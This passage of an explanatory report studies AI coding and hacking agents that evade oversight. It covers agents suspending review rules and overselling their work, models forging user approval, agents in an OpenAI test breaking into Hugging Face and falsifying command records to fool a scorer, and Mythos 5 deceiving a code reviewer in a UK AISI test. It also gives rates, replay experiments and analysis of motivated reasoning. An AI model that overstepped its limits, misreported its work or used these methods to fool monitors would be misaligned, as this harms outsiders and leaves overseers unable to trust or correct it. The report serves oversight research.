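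The study defines monitor evasion as weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. The check could be a test, a required review or a rule about who may approve changes. This category is broader than concealment because it includes cases where the agent openly tells the user what it has done. A case is severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent suspended the rule that someone else had to approve changes to the shared code, added its own unreviewed work, and then restored the rule. It told the user only that the automatic tests had passed and that it was merging the work. In a typical milder case, an agent skips an automatic check, apparently out of habit, on work that a person will still review.

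Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. Monitor evasion of any severity appeared in 14.7% and 0.7%, respectively. The headline figure of about 2% therefore describes only SWE-chat, and the severe rate across both collections is closer to 1.1%. One user accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for agents to break. Many other sessions had no review to evade, so the rate depends partly on how people set up their projects.

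Claude Opus 5 judged every session against written criteria. Because the behaviour is so rare, even a small error rate matters. Wrongly marking 1% of innocent sessions as severe would produce about 49 false cases among the SWE-chat sessions, half as many as the study found in total. To guard against this, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued for the agent's innocence in each severe case and then decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers also read samples themselves and revised the criteria.

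These precautions mostly reduce false accusations, and the study probably misses some real cases. The judge had to treat a case as not severe unless the transcript contained strong evidence. It also had trouble with omissions, such as an agent calling its work ready without starting a required review, because finding them requires checking the whole transcript. However, some users may not have minded the evasion. One kept asking for changes after the agent had repeatedly overridden the project's protections.

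The agents' reasons resemble those in Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. They often described skipping a check as "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when they considered the change small. They also tended to claim that failing tests were unrelated to their work, but seldom checked.

The study separately measured overselling, which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. This is closer to concealment from the user. Overselling appeared in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, though only 1.8% had a severe case, such as a claim that an unfinished review had passed.

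### Why 2% and 0.001% are not comparable

The two figures count different things, so dividing one by the other does not show that ordinary coding agents evade oversight about 1,900 times as often as early versions of Mythos Preview hid their misconduct.

| | Early Mythos Preview | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | under 0.001% | 1.9% |
| What counts | breaking a rule, apparently knowingly, and trying to hide it | severe weakening of a check, open or hidden |
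| Unit | one interaction | one whole session |
| Users | Anthropic's staff | programmers who shared their sessions |
| How cases came to light | automated monitoring and other internal reports | a model judged every session |

The unit alone can make a large difference. Anthropic also reports that the early versions tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, where a completion is a single response from the model. This is closer to what Transluce measured. Suppose that a session contains 100 responses and that each independently has a 0.01% chance of including such an attempt. The share of sessions with at least one attempt is then

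1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

which is not far from 1.9%. Real attempts probably cluster in a few difficult sessions, so the true share would be lower. But a rate per response can look a hundred times smaller than a rate per session for the same conduct.

Anthropic's figures also leave out any concealment that escaped detection. Anthropic says its monitoring system reduces a huge volume of activity to about 30 summaries a week for a researcher to read. It let a member of METR's staff try to evade the system, and their best strategy succeeded almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find and exploit such gaps reliably, but the measured rate would not rise if it did.

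### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives newer figures. The two are the same model with different safeguards. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and planned to launch other agents with their permission checks off in fewer than 0.001%. Anthropic believes the first rate is probably lower than that of Mythos 5, the model that took unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's security test. Anthropic found no long-running strategy to evade oversight.

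Some of the cases involved deception. One deletion needed the user's explicit approval. The user had sent an approval message, but Fable 5.1 satisfied the check with a quotation the user had never written. In another case, a second agent refused to post a review without direct orders from a person. Fable 5.1 started a new agent and gave it instructions written as if they came from the user, including a false statement that the user had written the review. A safety filter blocked the command.

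False reports have become rarer in training. On tasks shared by several models, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6. But Mythos 5.1 is better than most earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and in some tests it completed a secret side task undetected more often than any other model. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so a low rate of detected evasion is less reassuring than it would be for an older model. The fall in false reports is somewhat more reliable evidence, because it comes from comparing each report with the model's actions and doesn't require the model to reveal its intentions.

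## Agents that falsified their own records in the Hugging Face incident

Checking an agent's report against its actions works only if the record of those actions is accurate. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Hundreds of agents in the same test also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July and the company's response. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research covers what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July.

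### How isolated agents came to work together

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task gives the agent a program and a known flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain hidden data, the "flag", and submit it as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

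Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, because a real flaw does not always give an attacker a way to the hidden data. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs have this problem. Even the low end of that range implies about 270 impossible tasks out of 898, but OpenAI found only 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Either the developers' estimate is too high, or models had obtained some of the correct answers in ways the developers did not intend.

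From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Agents that were looking for a way around an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, one of them used the store to leave a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

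The impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

The agents reached the internet through weaknesses in the software store and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's own servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

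About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with safeguards.

### The check that did not exist

Within four hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program, and one agent had confirmed that the method worked. They therefore did not need Hugging Face to find the answers.

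They did not simply submit these flags, because the task instructions told them to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer, probably another model, would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag.

An agent that had already seen its flag therefore had evidence of cheating in its own transcript. The agents called this being "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks. A poisoned agent had to make it look as though it had obtained the flag properly and get rid of the earlier evidence. The agents worked on three kinds of solution: replacing the program with one that was easier to attack, interfering with the scorer, and falsifying their transcripts.

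In fact, OpenAI had never set up the check. METR believes any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

The agents' mistake was reasonable, since the instructions had threatened to fail anyone who used another method. The threat may have deterred some agents, as the notice about human review seems to have deterred Kimi K3 in Ozer and Nti's experiment. But it mostly led the agents on the message board, who were already trying to cheat, to try to avoid leaving evidence.

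*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to the investigators, nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately. The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. A model then assigned each agent one main motive, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%.

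OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions. METR's account better explains why agents that could already produce every answer kept going. But METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and it found that many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

### What the agents changed

One agent with a very large budget became the main organiser of efforts to deceive the scorer. It was itself poisoned, and more than 15% of the assignments it gave other agents involved manipulating transcripts.

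On 9 July another agent announced on the message board that it had inserted false output into the record of one of its own commands. Others copied it, and at least 30 agents had done the same by the end of the day. By 11 July, agents had found ways to make the transcript show one command when the computer had run another.

METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it had were clearly interested in tampering with those transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%, contained false records of what a command had done.

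The false records that the investigators saw were all small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found no agent that had used the method to fake a complete solution. When one agent asked whether it could do so, the developer of the method said yes but advised against trying it yet.

The method had limits that would have helped a careful reviewer. An agent had to prepare the falsification, and the preparation was visible in its transcript. The method also could not remove anything already in the transcript, so it did not help agents that had already seen their flags.

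Some of the agents tried to delete or rewrite records of their earlier actions by editing the logs they could reach, although they usually realised that a scorer would probably rely on a different copy. One wrote, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." In the transcripts it studied, METR found no case in which an agent successfully changed an earlier part.

That finding covers events only up to 13 July. On 19 July, agents took control of more of OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the investigators can't rule out that agents successfully edited their records after the period studied.

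The 7% figure applies only to agents that had used the message board. If 20,000 agents took the test and only the 96 falsified anything, they would make up about 0.5% of the total. Nobody has published a search of the other transcripts, so the true share could be higher.

In at least three of the 96 cases, agents seem to have falsified a record on their own before the announcement on 9 July. In most of the others, agents used methods they had found on the board, much as virus writers had borrowed the Mutation Engine. The 7% is therefore better evidence of how quickly a method spreads among agents that can communicate than of how likely an isolated agent is to think of it.

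### A disagreement about which records were affected

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like these.

Both statements could be true. OpenAI's monitors may read a separate record that the agents did not reach, or OpenAI may mean only that no agent managed to change the record of its past actions. METR's report does not discuss the claim because METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing. The difference matters because a monitor that read the same transcripts as METR would have received some false information about what the agents had done.

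### Three researchers and a thousand transcripts

Two METR staff members and one Redwood Research researcher carried out the investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

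On the first two visits, the investigators had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. To check that little was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and found the likely author of all but one.

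Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, search and summarise them. Sol made many errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review of the episode, also by a model, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious.

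METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but is not confident it would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, though that model could have made similar mistakes.

The investigators nearly missed the false records. An earlier search for deception did not find them, and the investigators found them only on their third visit, on the second-to-last day by Cotra's account. Even the later search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the figure of 96 is more likely to be too low than too high.

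The conclusion that all the falsification was small is less secure, because a larger and more careful effort would have been harder to find. METR considers such an effort unlikely because it would expect agents to have gone through intermediate stages between crude tests and falsification that left no trace, and it found no sign of them. This argument is fairly strong here because the agents developed their methods on a message board the investigators could read.

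### Open plans and an automated target

In their chains of thought, the agents wrote openly about falsifying their records. The investigators searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. This is strange, because a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen both the falsified command and the plan to falsify it. One agent briefly considered this possibility and wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

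METR suggests a possible explanation: the agents may have learned that scorers do not look at their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write there. This would fit OpenAI's earlier experiment with a model penalised for what its reasoning revealed. But the search could find only plans that agents had written down recognisably, so it can't show that every agent was equally open.

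Whenever the investigators found an agent's stated reason for tampering with a transcript, it was to trick the automated scorer. Agents also often wrote about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. The MegaCorp agents had treated the filter and the antivirus software in much the same way.

The agents rarely deceived people, and mostly targeted outsiders when they did. Besides the misleading description of the code change, one agent chose a stolen Hugging Face account that looked well established to make its request for a private dataset more likely to succeed.

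These details make a long-term plan against OpenAI's staff less likely, but they do not make the transcripts more reliable. Cotra points out that the agents were developing techniques that would affect the same records a person might review. A false output misleads an investigator who reads it, whether or not the agent had that investigator in mind.

Some agents held back. At least one recognised that another agent was probably uploading malicious files to Hugging Face and decided to stay out of it. A second agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. A third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the email was never sent. The third agent had itself found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and developed the first successful attack.

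Such restraint was unusual. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent tried to tell a human about the attack. The investigators found between three and six that considered it, but these agents either decided that reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it. One noted that there was no user to notify. Agents that refused to join limited their own part in the attack but did not warn OpenAI about the others.

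### Unprompted, but hardly untrained

Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt the agents received. METR's summary of the instructions includes no instruction to hide or alter anything. On that evidence, the agents that first falsified their records did so without being told to.

It is less clear whether agents that joined later acted without being told to. Many received assignments and requests from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. An agent that tested a falsification method because the organiser assigned it that task was following an instruction, as the MegaCorp analyst was, though the instruction came from another agent rather than a person.

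Training played a part in the wider behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training took place while agents had an unsanctioned message board and unintended access to the internet. According to OpenAI, the first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the software store.

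Training had also rewarded breaking out of a task's limits. One agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that offered no way to set one. It took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and also earned the reward.

OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. In one run, agents also probed their surroundings more often.

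There is less evidence about the falsified records themselves. OpenAI says the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs to trick an evaluator. It does not say how often this happened in training, whether it became more common, or whether it was ever rewarded. Training clearly encouraged the cheating, probing and cooperation that made the falsification possible. It may also have encouraged the falsification directly, or taught the models more generally to think about what graders reward, but the published evidence doesn't establish either.

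Researchers could test whether the warning that other methods would fail affected how often the model tampered with its transcript by giving it the same impossible tasks with and without the warning. The METR and Redwood investigators could not run this experiment because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident, even for its own researchers.

In a related comparison, OpenAI measured how often a model attempting ExploitGym compromised systems outside its task, first with the simple instructions OpenAI uses for research and then with the instructions and surrounding program that customers get. In preliminary results, the rate was more than 100 times lower with the customer version. If that holds up, the behavior the models had learned in training depended heavily on the setting, and the test had put them in an especially bad one.

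### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and it continued.

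The monitoring tool had worked, and the people who responded had correctly identified the source but misjudged how serious the problem was. More accurate transcripts would not have corrected that misjudgment, though someone who read the agents' messages to each other might have made a different decision.

A week later, the agents used the software store so heavily that it failed. When OpenAI investigated on 5 July, it found that someone had gained administrator access to the store. It blocked the weakness that had given agents this access and rebuilt the store, which also erased the old message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the incident response leaders had not yet understood the significance of the message board. On 8 July, agents were leaving messages for each other again.

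OpenAI staff did not link their agents to the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving access rights from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

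OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and at first treated the incident mainly as a security failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It calls the incident the most severe of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

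The alerts in June and July came from network activity, a failed service and unusual access requests, none of which depended on the agents' own account of what they were doing. Similarly, a malfunction exposed the intruders at Vodafone Greece. But the earliest warning would probably have come from the agents' reasoning, in which they wrote excitedly about the message board on the first evening. OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents made so little effort to hide their thinking.

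## An agent that disguised its actions when a reviewer objected

On the morning of 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the attack on Hugging Face, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of their test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They soon found that an agent in a hacking test had tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and had covered up what it was doing when someone objected.

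In the test, agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs.

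These counts don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions came from one agent's long effort and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

### From a malicious change to a cover-up

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the main run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then guessed that its target used software from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, and looked for projects that seemed related. It chose one belonging to a developer who had nothing to do with the test, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and used invented identities to press the developer to accept it.

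Another developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent answered, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It described the problem as an honest mistake and pretended to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. The project never accepted the change, and the agent kept trying until it had used up its text budget.

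The edits were detection evasion because they made the attack harder for a reviewer to recognise. The agent knew about the reviewer, who was an obstacle to its goal, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The agent hid its intentions from outsiders, but the public accounts describe no attempt to alter the transcript that AISI's staff would read. The agent's use of Tor to get past restrictions on GitHub set off AISI's alarm. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

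Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to influence the review with hidden instructions. In six, it repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. AISI had written that no agent attacked AISI's own systems, so this computer was presumably part of the isolated environment where the agents worked.

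### The conditions AISI had set up

AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools and, like OpenAI, had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. These choices made the attack possible but do not explain why an agent would deceive a stranger. AISI's monitoring was also too general. It looked for unusual traffic after the fact, and a monitor built for the test might have stopped the agent sooner.

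The task probably contributed more. It was hard, and some of the instructions mistakenly barred agents from the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with those instructions. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the task didn't have to be impossible for agents to take such actions.

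AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told. The standing instructions listed some forbidden systems and encouraged agents not to give up if their first approach failed. That encouragement is ordinary advice for a puzzle, and much milder than MegaCorp's order to accept no errors for any reason.

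AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. It introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of those tests around the end of September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Replaying the attack with better information

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether this explained its conduct. They replayed the run for AISI from just before the model submitted the malicious code. A simulator supplied the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

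The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the agent used to continue its task. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers tried nine different numbers of clarifications, with 25 runs for each number and up to 50 turns per run. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the task's scope.

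With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the order clearly had a large effect.

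One of the 16 clarifications had already stated that the maintainers were not authorised targets, so an order seems to have mattered more than information. The edited summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so in the three remaining runs the model had contradictory notes and followed the wrong part. An operator would more often put such an order in the task instructions, where it might have more effect.

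Other models' actions also contradicted their answers, as Mythos 5's did. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear contradiction only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

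A model can answer one way and act another without lying. A direct question draws its attention to harm that it may not consider while working. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have the training data to test this.

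Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of argument that they judged invalid. The most common, found in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that a settings file for an AI coding tool suggested the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such tools. In 17% of answers, the model argued that a proper test would never permit an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the test. This argument assumes that the test called for the attack.

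All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also reached this conclusion more often as its attack went on. Opus 5 assessed what the agent had observed in 25 runs and found that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs and towards a link in only one.

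Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning shaped by the desired conclusion. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than any other model they tested, but this is partly because it often gave the wrong answer. A model that correctly concludes the maintainer is real has no need to argue otherwise. The one-sidedness of the arguments and their growth during the attack are better evidence of motivated reasoning.

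The replays start before anyone has objected to the code, so they measure how readily a model attacks but provide little evidence of how readily it covers up an attack once someone has noticed.

### Four break-ins without a cover-up

After disclosing three break-ins by Claude models in July, Anthropic found a fourth only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some of the relevant ones. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes all four:

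- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for software in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one it was supposed to attack, because they had nearly the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
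- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented this, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

In all four cases, the instructions wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of them.

As in the UK incident, Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same command outputs one at a time, without the history of the task. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. When asked directly soon after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of answers, but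 by the time it published the package it almost never did.

Anthropic also replayed the decision to upload the package. With more realistic evidence, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against the target in about 45% of runs. Stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

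AISI's clarifications had been almost as blunt but had stopped no attacks, perhaps because of where they appeared. When Anthropic reminded the model of the task's limits immediately before an action, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary, after which the model could continue for up to 50 turns.

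Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the rate of action against it from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Teaching models to recognise the real internet would therefore not have been enough to prevent all four incidents.

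Mythos 5's faulty reasoning also made its actions harder to detect. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no sign that the model intended the reasoning to hide its actions.

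### Better behaviour, or better recognition of a test

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the Claude models they tested, and that later models did better. AISI had eight models attempt hacking challenges in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions in a hacking challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits.

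| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's category was broader and included faking an identity or deceiving a person, and its automated tester tried to provoke misconduct. The two columns differ widely for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which shows how much these rates depend on the test, so neither column predicts how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

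Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when something legitimately blocked the model. It released the other version, which its staff found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave more tasks of this kind to a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training. The copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

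That comparison is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It doesn't show that training caused the whole drop in attacks, because the newer models were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of AISI's scenarios, and later Claude models raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test.

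A model's behavior in a test can depend on what kind of test it thinks it is in. If it believes that its targets are simulated, it may conclude that attacking them is harmless, and the test will then overstate how often it would attack real ones. A model may also hold back because it believes someone is checking whether it behaves well, in which case the test will understate the danger. In Anthropic's scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, which makes their conduct harder to judge than the same conduct on the real internet.

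Newer Claude models also seem more likely to act on their suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal evidence linked this suspicion to a choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

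OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend in AISI's scenarios. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have considered its attacks harmless. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 usually gave practical obstacles, rather than harm or the scope of its task, as its reason for stopping, so its result is less reassuring than it looks.

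A model can also think it is in a simulation when it is doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found statements of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They therefore advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when the model has written that its environment isn't real.

### Why only the UK incident involved a cover-up

The UK incident differs most clearly from Anthropic's four in that it involved a reviewer. The agent in the UK test could not get its code into the project unless a person accepted it, and another developer had publicly called the code malicious. To continue with the plan, the agent had to make the code look innocent. PyPI published Mythos 5's package without such a review and removed it within an hour. Anthropic's account of the four incidents doesn't mention anyone challenging a model while it was working, so the models had less to gain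 from hiding their actions.

Mythos 5 was the model in both the PyPI incident and the main UK run, so a difference between models cannot explain why it covered up only one of them. But the instructions differed. Anthropic told the model in its test that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to think PyPI was simulated. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they had less reason to suspect a simulation. AISI wrote in August that it could not yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If Mythos 5 thought the reviewer was a character in the exercise, it may have treated deceiving that person as part of the challenge.

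The incidents also differ less than the word "concealment" suggests. Mythos 5 also used deception when it gave its PyPI package a name that a user in the exercise expected to install, but it was deceiving a target, not anyone overseeing the model. The agent in the UK test deceived the people who reviewed a project's code. Neither incident involved falsified transcripts like those of the Hugging Face agents.

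One public objection in one run can't establish that objections cause cover-ups. In five of the other UK runs, Mythos 5 tried to influence an AI reviewer that it only expected, so a model can try to get around a reviewer that hasn't objected or doesn't even exist. AISI could test the effect of the objection by replaying the main run from a later point, with and without the public warning.

It could also vary whether the agent is allowed to give up. Anthropic did this by adding an instruction that its research model could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

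## Which pressures bring evasion about

The table below sets the main cases of evasion against the five questions from the opening section.

| Case | Detector | Did the agent know of it? | Did it stand in the way? | Was an honest route open? | What had training or selection favoured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic viruses | Signature scanners | The authors did | Yes | Not for a virus | Nothing; people designed them |
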